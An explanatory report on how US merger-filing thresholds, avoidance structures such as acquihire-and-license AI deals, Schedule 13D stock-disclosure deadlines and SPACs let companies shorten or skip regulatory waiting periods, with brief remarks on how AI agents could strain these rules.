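None of these cases depended on the conduct of AI agents, so their implications for AI-run organizations can only be inferred. A clean team works because the people who see the target's data do not set the buyer's prices. If one AI system does both jobs, or several agents share a memory, that separation disappears. The XCL order bars disclosure to any "employee" responsible for pricing. Software is not an employee, but a judge would probably apply the ban to it anyway. Deleting the data after a failed deal would also be difficult if the buyer had trained a model on it.

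The daily penalty deters companies even less when they can act quickly. Verdun took two days to contact EP about prices, whereas connected agents could align thousands of prices within minutes of the signing. The penalty accrues by the day, no matter how many decisions the companies make that day. If the harm persists, the government can count every day until the wait ends, as it did with Flakeboard. But if the agents coordinate for one day and then separate, the maximum penalty for the two companies combined is $106,176. They could gain far more than that by moving the target's customers to the buyer.

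Agents might be easier to catch than people, because software can record every message and every use of a file. Those records help only if the company keeps them and an investigator asks for them. A penalty based on turnover, or on a multiple of the profit from the violation, would at least not shrink as the agents got faster.

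## How do companies structure deals so that no filing is required?

The daily penalty applies only to mergers that the companies had to report, and 80–85% of American deals are not reportable. Most of these are small. Some are large but fit an exemption, and companies structured others so that they would not have to file.

### The 2026 threshold and the exemptions

Since February 2026, a buyer has had to file only if the deal will leave it holding more than $133.9 million of the target's shares or assets, according to DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds*. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* explains that this threshold is adjusted each year based on the gross national product.

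The size of the companies doesn't matter in deals worth more than $535.5 million. For deals between the minimum filing threshold and that figure, the parties generally have to file only if one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* (2026) calls this the size-of-person test. A start-up with little revenue and few assets on its books can therefore sell itself for $500 million without a filing, even to one of the largest companies in the world.

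Some purchases are exempt because of what the buyer acquires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR Part 802* exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business, some real estate, reserves of oil, gas and coal, and shares bought solely as an investment. The investment exemption covers at most 10% of a company's voting shares, and non-voting shares don't count.

Two further gaps matter for technology companies. The FTC office that runs the program has long held that a non-exclusive license, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others, is not an asset. Hiring people, even important ones, does not count as an acquisition either, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

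A company that doesn't have to file avoids the paperwork and the month's wait. It also saves the filing fee, which starts at $35,000 for deals below $189.6 million, according to Thompson Hine's *FTC Announces Annual Adjustment to HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*. If the merger would reduce competition, the main benefit is probably that officials may never hear of it.

### Many small purchases in place of a large one

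The filing threshold applies to the total value of what the buyer will hold in one company. Buying that company's shares in installments doesn't avoid a filing, because the holdings add up, but purchases from unrelated sellers count separately. For example, a dialysis company that buys a chain of twenty clinics for $400 million will normally have to file and wait. If it buys the same clinics from twenty unrelated owners for $20 million each, it never has to file, even though patients end up with the same choice of clinics.

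In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann tested what happens when more deals escape review. Congress raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million in February 2001. Filings fell from 4,926 in fiscal 2000 to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, partly because a merger boom had just ended. Wollmann compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required a filing, and mergers within an industry with mergers across industries.

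Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that size range rose sharply. Wollmann found no similar rise among larger deals. A general boom or slump would have affected both groups, so the change in the law is the most likely cause. But small companies may have responded differently to the end of the boom, and companies with the same industry code don't always compete.

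This is some of the best evidence that the waiting period deters companies from merging, because it shows what they did once the wait no longer applied. It does not show how much harm the extra mergers caused.

*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) covers more than 4,000 proposed purchases of individual dialysis clinics. When a deal required a filing, the FTC usually made the buyer give up clinics in places where the purchase would have left patients with little choice. It almost never did so when the deal was exempt from filing. After the exempt purchases, patients were hospitalized more often and fewer survived.

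Lost competition may not be why patients fared worse. In *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (2020), Paul Eliason and colleagues studied more than 1,200 purchases of independent clinics by large chains. They also found worse outcomes for patients, but concluded that greater market power could not explain them. The chains replaced nurses with less skilled technicians and gave larger doses of drugs that paid well, wherever they bought clinics.

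If Eliason and colleagues are right, more merger filings would have saved few patients, since antitrust officials can object only to a loss of competition. That would not change Wollmann's finding that the FTC acted on the deals it heard about and missed similar ones.

The cost of making each deal limits this strategy. Somebody has to find the seller, check its accounts and negotiate a contract, and twenty small purchases require that work twenty times. If AI agents did this work, a series of small purchases would become cheaper relative to a single large one. A threshold based on the size of each deal would then cover less of what an AI-run organization buys. This is an inference, since the dialysis studies predate such agents.

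### Deals priced just below the threshold

If companies ignored the filing threshold, the number of deals would change smoothly as deal value rose past it. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value.

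After such deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyers and their competitors. The competitors' gains are stronger evidence of weakened competition than the buyers' gains, because a merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its rivals.

Some of the extra deals in the 40% excess may have been harmless, since a company may trim its price to avoid a month's wait and a filing fee even if officials would have cleared the purchase. Round-number pricing is a weaker explanation for the excess, because the threshold has changed every year since 2005. Most of these companies probably did not break the law. In HSF Kramer's view, parties may deliberately price a deal just under the threshold to avoid a filing, provided that the buyer really pays that price.

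A drug company may buy a competitor's unfinished drug to stop its development and protect a product it already sells. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, looks for this kind of harm in data on more than 16,000 drug projects. Among projects that had changed owners, those that overlapped with the buyer's own products, meaning that they treated the same condition in the same way, were about 23% less likely to continue than those that did not overlap.

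They estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, and such purchases occurred disproportionately just below the reporting threshold.

Buyers dropped more overlapping projects when they had few competitors or when their own patents had many years left. This pattern fits protecting an existing product better than it fits scientific failure. A buyer might also drop a project because it duplicates work or because the buyer knows the field well enough to see that the drug will fail. The percentage is an estimate for the whole sample, and the method cannot identify which purchases were meant to stop a drug's development.

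In 2021 the FTC published a study of 819 unreported purchases that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019. Excluding hiring deals and patent purchases, 616 were worth at least $1 million. Ninety-four of these exceeded the deal-size threshold at the time, so the companies presumably relied on the size-of-person test or an exemption. Nine more would have exceeded it if the price had included later payments to founders and key staff.

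These figures show that a small group of buyers can acquire about 62 companies or businesses a year without a waiting period. The study did not measure what happened to the targets or to prices, so it is not evidence that the purchases did harm.

### When avoidance is illegal

Under an FTC rule, if companies use a transaction or other device to avoid filing, the agencies must ignore it and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, 2010). The FTC says a device that only delays the filing also breaks the rule.

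The first cases concerned investors who wanted to buy into a company without alerting it. The threshold was then $15 million, and an investor who crossed it had to tell the target. Some investors had an investment bank buy further shares and hold them, under a contract that let either side later transfer the shares to the investor. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and added the two holdings together. Donald Trump paid $750,000 in 1988 to settle one of these cases.

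In 2016, Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical equipment business to Canon before its financial year ended on 31 March, which was too soon for a merger review. Canon therefore paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options to buy the remaining shares. A company created for the purpose held the voting shares until December, when Canon had clearance and used its options. Antitrust agencies argued that Canon had been the real owner since March, because it alone bore the risk that the business would lose value.

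Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in 2019, a combined 0.08% of the price. FTC staff later wrote that Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may have been legitimate but did not excuse the arrangement. Staff ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. The parties have broken no rule if they chose the structure for an unrelated tax benefit and it happened to remove the need to file.

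A target can pay its shareholders a special dividend just before a sale, which lowers the company's value and may bring the price under the filing threshold. The FTC has withdrawn informal staff guidance from 2003 that said such a dividend could never be a device for avoiding a filing.

In November 2025 the agency warned the drug maker Novo Nordisk about its bid for Metsera, which was developing weight-loss drugs. Novo proposed to pay $6 billion before filing, much as Canon had. Pfizer, which already had clearance, bought Metsera instead.

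### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

AI companies can obtain most of what a start-up has without buying it. They hire its founders and best engineers and pay for a non-exclusive license to its technology. The start-up continues to exist with fewer people, and its investors receive some or all of the license fee. The table gives the prices the press reported.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported price | What the buyer obtained |
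|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost the whole team and a license |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders, other researchers and a license |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, other researchers and a license |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | About $900 million | The chief executive, other staff and a license |
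| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17–20 billion | The founder, the president, core engineers and a license |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Job offers to 109 staff and a license |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the first of these deals, between Microsoft and Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and nearly all of its staff, and paid for a license. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, enlarged a line of credit to Inflection, and promised to lend it engineers during the transition.

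The CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team was a merger. The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise is a set of business activities rather than a legal entity. The team's knowledge was central to Inflection's activities, and the license let the team continue Inflection's plans inside Microsoft. The CMA said that a group of employees with the right knowledge might count as an enterprise even without other assets.

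Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 4 September 2024, because Inflection had few users and its competitors did not regard it as a serious threat. By then Microsoft had employed Inflection's team for more than five months. Britain does not generally require companies to report a merger or wait for approval, so the CMA could examine the deal only after it had taken effect.

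A close relationship between AI companies does not always count as a merger in Britain. According to the law firm Weil, the Competition and Markets Authority found that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, in part because their agreements on computing power and distribution were not exclusive.

The American test is narrower and depends on whether the buyer acquired voting shares or assets. Nvidia and Groq did not file for their licensing deal. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq designs chips for running AI models after training. Nvidia paid about $20 billion, which makes this by far the largest such deal, though Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion.

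The Department of Justice opened an inquiry soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The department could seek a fine but would probably not undo the deal. *规避反垄断审查？*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that people familiar with the inquiry said it might find no wrongdoing. The inquiry was apparently still open at the end of October 2026, and neither agency seems to have announced a penalty for any deal of this type.

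Nvidia defends the deal by saying that the license is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that engineers may change employers. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that all of this can be true even though Groq can no longer compete as it did. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made the related argument, in a letter to Nvidia, that a license to Groq's designs is worth less to other companies once the people who would have improved the designs work for Nvidia.

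The prices support the senators' argument. Groq had a valuation of about $7 billion before the deal, and Nvidia paid well over twice that for a non-exclusive license and the right to hire some of its staff. Investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026, according to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026). That is about half the earlier valuation, but it also shows that the deal did not leave Groq an empty shell.

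If Nvidia chose the structure to skip the review, the deal seems to fail the FTC staff's test for breaking the avoidance rule. HSF Kramer disagrees because the arrangement has none of the features of past cases. Nobody held shares for Nvidia, and the parties did not plan to change the structure after clearance.

Another obstacle seems harder to overcome, because the agencies must apply the law to the substance of the deal, and the FTC's own reading is that the substance includes neither shares nor an asset. The government would have to show that the license was exclusive in practice, as it might be if the start-up closed soon after granting it, but Groq's new funding makes that hard to show.

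Even a successful case would not deter the next buyer, because a full year of maximum daily penalties would come to about 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the Department of Justice is asking whether it would give Nvidia control of an important channel for distributing AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The Groq deal cost more but took effect without a wait.

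The Poolside deal may fall partly under the filing rules. According to the investor letter that announced it, the deal is not an acquisition. The license and job offers require no filing, but Nvidia is also paying $1 billion for a stake of roughly 8%. That is far above the filing threshold, so Nvidia would have to wait to complete that part unless an exemption applied, such as the one for non-voting shares.

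### What it would cost to close the gaps

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. Companies file for about 2,000 deals a year, or 15–20% of all deals, which implies a total of 10,000 to 13,400. If Congress required a filing for every deal, the agencies would receive 8,000 to 11,400 more filings each year, and buyers would pay another $280–400 million at today's minimum fee. At 37 hours per side on the old form, companies would also spend about 590,000 to 840,000 hours preparing the additional filings, mostly for harmless deals.

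Returning to the $15 million threshold would cost less, but the agencies received nearly 5,000 filings in the last full year under it. Filings are already rising, from 227 in November 2025 to 260 in November 2026, according to Robinson. Without more staff, the agencies could have less time for large deals if they had to review many more small ones.

Another option is to let competition authorities order a filing for a deal below the usual thresholds if it worries them, as Sweden and Norway do. This adds few filings, but it leaves companies less certain that they may close, and officials have to learn of a deal before it closes. American agencies can already sue over a merger of any size, but few of their cases concern unreported deals, probably because they seldom hear of such deals in time.

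Lawmakers can instead require particular companies to report what they buy. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to tell the European Commission about planned acquisitions of any size in the digital sector, but does not make them wait. In Britain, companies the CMA has designated as having strategic market status, such as Google and Apple, must report certain share purchases worth £25 million or more and then wait five working days.

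American agencies can impose similar duties in a settlement. In 2021 the FTC required DaVita, a large dialysis chain, to get the agency's approval before buying any more clinics in Utah over the next ten years.

This approach would add far fewer filings. If the five companies in the FTC's study had reported every purchase worth $1 million or more, they would have added about 62 filings a year, or 3% of the current number. Officials would also see a buyer's whole series of small purchases. But somebody has to choose the companies in advance, and a fast-growing buyer could complete many purchases before joining the list.

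None of these measures would clearly have delayed the Groq deal, because they apply to mergers or share purchases. To delay a deal like that, the FTC or Congress would have to change what counts as an acquisition. The FTC made a similar change in 2013, when it required filings for certain exclusive licenses to drug patents.

A new rule could require a filing for any license worth more than the threshold if the buyer also hires the licensor's founders or a large part of its technical staff within, say, a year. Few deals combine the two, so the rule would add few filings. Companies would soon try to avoid it by hiring slightly fewer people or waiting a little longer, but regulators could then apply the avoidance rule, because there would be a definite filing requirement to enforce.

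## How much stock can a buyer acquire before it must disclose?

The investors in the early avoidance cases wanted to buy into a company before anyone noticed. A separate American law, the Williams Act of 1968, limits how long buyers can keep such purchases secret. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report, Schedule 13D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In it, the buyer must identify itself, state its plans for the company and list its recent trades.

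For more than fifty years the buyer had ten calendar days to file. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the deadline to five business days, effective 5 February 2024. Investors who do not seek influence over the company can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G, and large institutions among them get more time to file.

The buyer may keep buying until the filing deadline and after it has filed. The deadline therefore limits how long it can buy in secret, but not how much it can buy. The law's main drafter, Senator Harrison Williams, first proposed a stricter rule that would have forbidden purchases beyond the threshold without prior disclosure, but he later withdrew it, as Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues note in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (2013).

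### What each deadline allows

Suppose that 1% of a company's shares change hands on a normal day. A buyer passes 5% on a Monday and then buys a fifth of each day's volume, which adds 0.2% of the company a day. Under the old rule, it had to report by Thursday of the following week, eight trading days later, when it would hold 6.6%. Under the current rule, it must report by the next Monday, five trading days later, when it would hold 6.0%.

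In general, the stake at disclosure is 5% + *n* × *f* × *v*, where *n* is the number of trading days left before the disclosure deadline, *f* is the buyer's purchases as a share of normal volume, and *v* is the percentage of the company that normally trades each day. The table keeps *v* at 1% and adds a one-day deadline for comparison.

| Purchases as a share of normal volume | Ten calendar days | Five business days | One business day |
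|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

The shorter deadline removes three of the eight trading days, so a buyer can still build the same stake by trading 1.6 times as fast. A buyer that passes 5% on a Thursday or Friday loses only one or two trading days, because more of the old period fell on weekends. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Adopts Schedule 13D/G Amendments That Are Far Less Helpful to Investors* calls the SEC's changes "largely inconsequential" partly for this reason.

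Buying faster pushes up the share price and may reveal the buyer. This limits what an AI-run organization could gain from speed. It could decide on each purchase instantly, but it would still need people willing to sell. It might do better by building stakes in many companies at once, because the 5% test applies to each company separately.

No disclosure deadline limits how much stock a buyer can acquire on the day it passes 5%. If a large shareholder is ready to sell, the buyer can go from 4.9% to 9% in a single trade, and the time allowed for disclosure starts only with that trade.

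### What activist funds bought before they disclosed

Activist hedge funds buy a minority stake in a company and press its managers for changes. Bebchuk and colleagues studied about 2,000 Schedule 13D filings by these funds from 1994 to 2007. The median fund held 6.3% of the company when it filed. A quarter of the funds held more than 8.8%, and a tenth held more than 14.6%.

About 45% of the funds filed eight to ten days after they passed 5%. Their median stake was 6.2%, compared with 7.4% for funds that filed within a day, so waiting longer was not associated with larger stakes. Trading in the target's shares was about 400% above normal on the day a fund passed 5%, and the authors infer that funds do most of their extra buying on that day and the next. A shorter deadline would not affect those purchases.

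Bebchuk and colleagues were answering Wachtell Lipton, a law firm known for defending companies against takeovers, which petitioned the SEC in 2011 for a one-day disclosure deadline. By their account, the firm argued that computerized trading had made the ten-day window obsolete, and that shareholders who sold then would have received more for their shares if they had known about the buyer. The firm also pointed to Britain, Australia, Canada and Hong Kong, which allowed two to four days. Its evidence was a handful of large secret purchases. When the professors asked for systematic data, the firm's partners warned of "endless and ultimately inconclusive academic debate".

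The median stake did not grow between 1994 and 2007, which is evidence against the claim that faster trading had made secret purchases larger. The evidence is inconclusive because the firm was worried about extreme cases, which can grow without changing the median.

The two sides also disagreed over who should benefit from the rise in share price. Target companies' shares beat the market by about 6% from 20 days before a fund passed 5% ownership to 20 days after. Wachtell Lipton wanted more of that gain to go to the shareholders who sell. The professors replied that if funds cannot buy cheaply, fewer of them will invest, and other shareholders will lose the gains that activists bring.

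In the example above, the new deadline cuts the buyer's 6.6 percentage points by 0.6. If every share rises equally after disclosure, the buyer's profit from that rise falls by about 9%. This seems too little to deter many funds, and the benefit to sellers is also small.

Early disclosure may hurt a fund more by alerting the company's board. The board can adopt a poison pill, a defense that dilutes the holding of any investor who passes a set limit. Among 805 companies with such a defense, 76% had set the limit at 15% or less. The Williams Act does not limit how much stock an investor can buy, but early disclosure gives the board more time to set a limit.

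### What the 2024 change was likely to do

The SEC's staff had better data on timing than the professors because they took the buyers' own trades from the filings. They examined 2,370 reports from 2011 to 2021, mostly by investors who had bought on the open market. About 80% of these investors had bought their whole stake by what is now the deadline, and 97% had bought at least nine-tenths of it. Only about 42 a year were still buying after the deadline.

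The change should therefore affect share prices more than the size of buyers' stakes. For 534 buyers who used the full ten days, the target's shares beat the market by roughly 3% between the new deadline and the day after the filing. Under the new rule, people who sell in those last few days should receive more of that increase.

These figures show how investors behaved under the old rule, and some have probably sped up their buying since. Apparently no study has yet compared the stakes buyers disclosed before and after February 2024.

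Enforcement may matter as much as the length of the filing window. Bebchuk and colleagues found that about 10% of activist funds filed late, and the SEC estimates that 29% of all first-time Schedule 13D filings in 2022 were late.

### Elon Musk's late report on Twitter

The best-known late filer is Elon Musk, whose trust began buying Twitter shares on 31 January 2022. The dates below come from the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2026), except for 21 March, which is when his disclosure would have been due under the current deadline.

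| Date in 2022 | Stake in Twitter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Over 5% | The ten-day clock starts |
| 21 March | Not stated | A report would be due under the current rule |
| 24 March | Over 7% | The report is due |
| 1 April | Over 9% | The trust makes its last purchase before reporting |
| 4 April | Over 9% | Musk and the trust report the stake, and the share price rises 27% |

The trust legally bought about two percentage points during the time allowed for disclosure, and roughly as much again after the deadline. According to the complaint, Musk's wealth manager had told the broker to keep the purchases from raising the price. The broker repeatedly suggested getting legal advice about disclosure, but the manager did not consult a lawyer until 1 April.

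The SEC (2025) sued Musk in January 2025 and alleged he had saved at least $150 million by reporting late. The trades in the amended complaint give a similar figure. Between 25 March and 1 April the trust bought about 13.2 million shares for $515 million, or $39 each. At the closing price on 4 April, $49.97, the same shares would have cost about $144 million more. This estimate assumes that Musk would have bought as many at the higher price, and that a report on 24 March would have moved the market as much as the later one did.

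Musk called the delay inadvertent, which is no defense to the charge because the law applies regardless of the buyer's intent. He also said that the SEC had singled him out for criticizing the government, and that $150 million was an excessive fine when the agency had sought $100,000 in similar cases, according to DZRH's *Elon Musk loses bid to dismiss US SEC lawsuit over Twitter stake*.

The court refused to dismiss the case in early 2026. It held that the disclosure rule does not violate free speech and is not too vague to enforce, and that Musk had not yet produced enough evidence of selective enforcement (Ervine, 2026, *SEC v. Musk*).

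In May 2026 the SEC dropped its demand for the $150 million and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty, which the trust would pay without admitting the allegations. The SEC would also drop its case against Musk personally. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026) reports that, according to Musk's attorney, the agency had asked for more than $200 million in December 2024.

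Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement on 8 July 2026 despite "significant misgivings", according to Stempel's *US judge approves Elon Musk settlement with SEC despite misgivings, 'red flags'*. She stressed that courts have only a limited role in reviewing such agreements. The SEC conceded that it had never before settled this kind of violation with a trust alone, Gerut (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s judge has ‘significant misgivings’ about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*. Musk is the trust's only trustee and beneficiary.

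The SEC defended the penalty as the largest ever for this violation, but the penalty was 1% of the alleged saving. Late reporting is easy to catch because the report shows the delay. But a buyer that expects a penalty of 1% of its saving will still profit from reporting late, even if the SEC catches it every time.

### Derivatives and groups

A buyer can also avoid the 5% line without filing late by using cash-settled derivatives. Under this law, an investor generally counts as the owner of a share if it can vote or sell the share, and a cash-settled derivative doesn't let it do either. The investor signs a contract with a bank, which pays the investor the gain if the share price rises and collects from it if the price falls. The bank often buys the shares to cover its risk.

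An investor could therefore hold 4.9% of a company directly and have contracts on another 10% without having to file a report. When the contracts end, the bank no longer needs the shares it holds, and the investor is an obvious buyer for them.

In 2022 the SEC proposed to count many of these contracts as ownership, but left this out of the final rule, as Ballard Spahr's *SEC Modernizes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* (2023) notes. Instead, it explained when holders of such contracts may already count as owners under the existing rule. It also made clear that anyone who files a Schedule 13D must list all derivatives based on the company's shares, though the market gets this information only once the investor has to file.

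Several investors can also build a large undisclosed stake together. The law adds up their holdings if they agree to act as a group, but five funds that each hold 4.9% without an agreement own 24.5% of the company between them, and none has to report. People in the market call such a loose alliance a wolf pack.

One fund may start the pack by leaking its plans. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shining a Light on Strategically Leaked Plans of Activist Investors* (2020) explains that the investors it tips off can buy before the price jumps, and the fund gains friendly votes for its fight with the managers.

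The SEC considered new rules on what makes investors a group, but mostly issued guidance on the existing test instead. That test would be hard to apply to AI agents. If several funds used the same model, their agents might pick the same target in the same week without communicating, and investigators would find no agreement.

### Why the merger-filing rule can stop the same purchase

The merger-filing rule also applies to purchases on the stock market, so a buyer must stop at the $133.9 million threshold until the waiting period ends. In any company worth more than about $2.7 billion, the buyer reaches the threshold before it holds 5%. Musk's trust spent almost the threshold amount on Twitter shares on 25 March 2022 alone. The buyer must also notify the company, so it cannot buy the rest in secret.

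Most investors avoid this requirement through the investment exemption, but an activist who plans to influence the company cannot use it. The activist firm ValueAct relied on the exemption when it bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil-services companies that had agreed to merge. The Department of Justice sued in 2016, alleging that ValueAct had intended from the start to influence the merger and the companies' business. ValueAct paid $11 million to settle.

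Schedule 13D would have let ValueAct buy the same shares and report them afterwards. The merger-filing rule required it to stop at the threshold in each company and wait, even though it was not trying to take over either. The penalty was only about 0.4% of what it had spent. An activist can also stay below the threshold for longer by using cash-settled derivatives, which normally do not count towards it because they carry no votes.

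## How do companies reach the stock market without the usual registration wait?

A company usually goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The Securities Act of 1933 requires it to first file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business, finances and risks. It can't sell shares until that statement takes effect. In the meantime, it can show investors a draft and ask how many shares they want, but it can't take their money.

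### How a 20-day wait became a review

By law, a registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, even if nobody at the SEC has read it. According to Lynn (2025), in *Government Shutdown Blues*, lawyers count 19 periods of 24 hours from 5:30 p.m. on the filing date, including weekends and holidays, so a statement filed on the afternoon of 10 October takes effect at 5:30 p.m. on 29 October. An amendment normally restarts the count.

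Companies rarely use this right for an IPO. Instead, they put a delaying amendment on the cover page of the registration statement, a sentence that postpones the effective date until the SEC's staff declare the statement effective. The law firm Davis Polk calls it "confusing but seldom-noticed". The statute sets up a notify-and-wait system, but companies turn it into something close to prior approval by giving up the deadline.

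Pricing is one reason companies wait for SEC staff to declare a registration statement effective instead of letting it take effect automatically after 20 days. A company normally sets its price the evening before trading starts, once it knows how much investors want to buy. SEC Rule 430A lets it leave the price out of the statement, but only if the staff declare the statement effective. A company that relied on the 20 days would have to set its price almost three weeks early. It would also risk a stop order, which the SEC can use to suspend a misleading statement in the middle of a sale.

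SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know, not whether its shares are a good investment. They usually send their first comments about four weeks after the company files. The company answers and amends its registration statement, often over several rounds, and the review commonly takes two to four months. A company that files confidentially must make its filing public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. AI could draft the company's answers in hours, but that would shorten only the company's part of each round.

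### How a SPAC changes the order

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a listed shell that raises cash and later merges with a private company. Its founders, called sponsors, register the shell's IPO. Registration is quick because a shell has no products or past sales for officials to question. The public typically pays $10 a share, and the money goes into escrow. The sponsors usually get about a fifth of all the shares for almost nothing.

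The SPAC then typically has up to two years to find a private company to merge with. If it finds none in time, investors get their money back, as the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck explains. If it finds one, it signs a merger agreement, announces the deal and asks its shareholders to vote. Shareholders who don't want to own the merged company can redeem their shares for their part of the escrow money. After the merger, the private company takes the SPAC's place on the exchange.

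| Part of the process | Traditional IPO | SPAC merger before July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the public pays | The operating company waits | The shell waits, before it has chosen a company |
| Price | The company sets it at the end, after hearing from investors | The two sides negotiate it months before the merger |
| SEC review of the operating company | Before any public trading | After the SPAC's shares have begun trading on news of the deal |
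| Forecasts | Companies avoid publishing them, for fear of lawsuits | Companies published them and claimed legal protection |
| Liability of the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) | Covers what the operating company discloses | Clearly covered only the shell's IPO |

The SEC's staff also review the documents for a SPAC merger, often for months, so the private company may save little time. But it agrees its price and announces its funding before the review instead of after it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2023) argue that American law deliberately keeps the public from trading in a private company while information about it accumulates. In their view, the chief innovation of SPACs is to let the public trade on that information before the company goes public.

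The different treatment of forecasts came from a 1995 law that protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and warns of the risks. This protection, called a safe harbor, does not cover IPOs. SPACs took the view that a merger was not an IPO, so a start-up with no revenue could show investors its projected sales for years ahead.

### What happened to the shareholders

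Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan (2022), in *A Sober Look at SPACs*, studied the 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020. They calculated how much net cash stood behind each share at the merger. Leaving aside warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price, the calculation is:

net cash per share = (cash left after redemptions − fees) ÷ (public shares left + sponsors' shares).

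Suppose a SPAC sells 100 shares for $1,000, gives its sponsors 25 and owes $55 in fees. If nobody redeems, each share is backed by $7.56 in cash. If holders of 60 shares redeem at $10 each, the figure falls to $5.31, because the fees and the sponsors' shares stay the same. If holders of 90 redeem, it falls to $1.29.

In the actual sample, median net cash per share was $5.70 and the mean was $4.10, although SPACs typically valued their shares at $10 in the merger. Klausner and colleagues found that shareholders who kept their SPAC shares bore the difference, rather than the private companies. Those shareholders then suffered steep losses while the sponsors profited.

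The finance professor Jay Ritter reports in *Special Purpose Acquisition Company (SPAC) IPOs* (2026) that shares in companies that merged with SPACs in 2019 lost 25% on average over three years, while the market gained 10%. Shares in companies that merged in 2020 lost an average of 56% over three years, while the market gained 29%.

These losses are weak evidence in favor of the registration wait. In a follow-up study of later mergers, *Was the SPAC Crash Predictable?*, Klausner and Ohlrogge (2023) found that net cash per share was highly correlated with the share's later value, even after controlling for other influences. This suggests that much of the losses came from the sponsors' free shares and the fees, which a longer review would not have removed. Optimistic forecasts may have made the losses worse by persuading shareholders not to redeem their shares.

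Supporters of SPACs point out that IPOs have a hidden cost too. According to Ritter's data, IPO shares rose an average of 22% on their first day between 1990 and 2025, so a company that sold $100 million of stock might have raised up to $122 million. Underwriters also charge about 7% for an IPO, compared with 3–4% for a SPAC merger, according to Free Writings' *The Resurgence of SPACs* (2026), but those fees exclude the sponsors' shares, which are usually the larger cost.

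A SPAC also lets a company choose when to go public. Ursa Major, which makes propulsion systems for rockets and missiles, agreed to a $2.3 billion SPAC deal in August 2026. Its chief executive said the company wanted to time its fundraising around its customers' needs rather than the state of the stock market (Srivastava and Kalita, 2026, *Analysis-Defense, space firms turn to SPACs as investor appetite soars*).

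Another claimed advantage, secure funding, is less convincing. In Ritter's figures, the average redemption rate was above 85% in every quarter of 2023 and 2024, so most of the money in escrow never reached the private company, which had to rely on whatever other investors had promised.

### The 2024 rules and the revival of SPACs

In January 2024 the SEC voted 3 to 2 for new rules meant to treat SPAC mergers more like IPOs, according to DLA Piper's *SEC adopts final rules relating to special purpose acquisition companies* (2024). The rules took effect on 1 July. SPACs must now disclose more about sponsors' pay, conflicts of interest and the dilution of other shareholders. The private company shares legal responsibility for the merger's registration statement, and the safe harbor no longer covers SPACs' forecasts. Shareholders must normally get the merger documents at least 20 days before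 they vote, which adds a short waiting period while they decide whether to redeem their shares.

The table uses Ritter's data. The last column gives the average proportion of SPAC stock that holders redeemed in mergers during the final quarter of each year.

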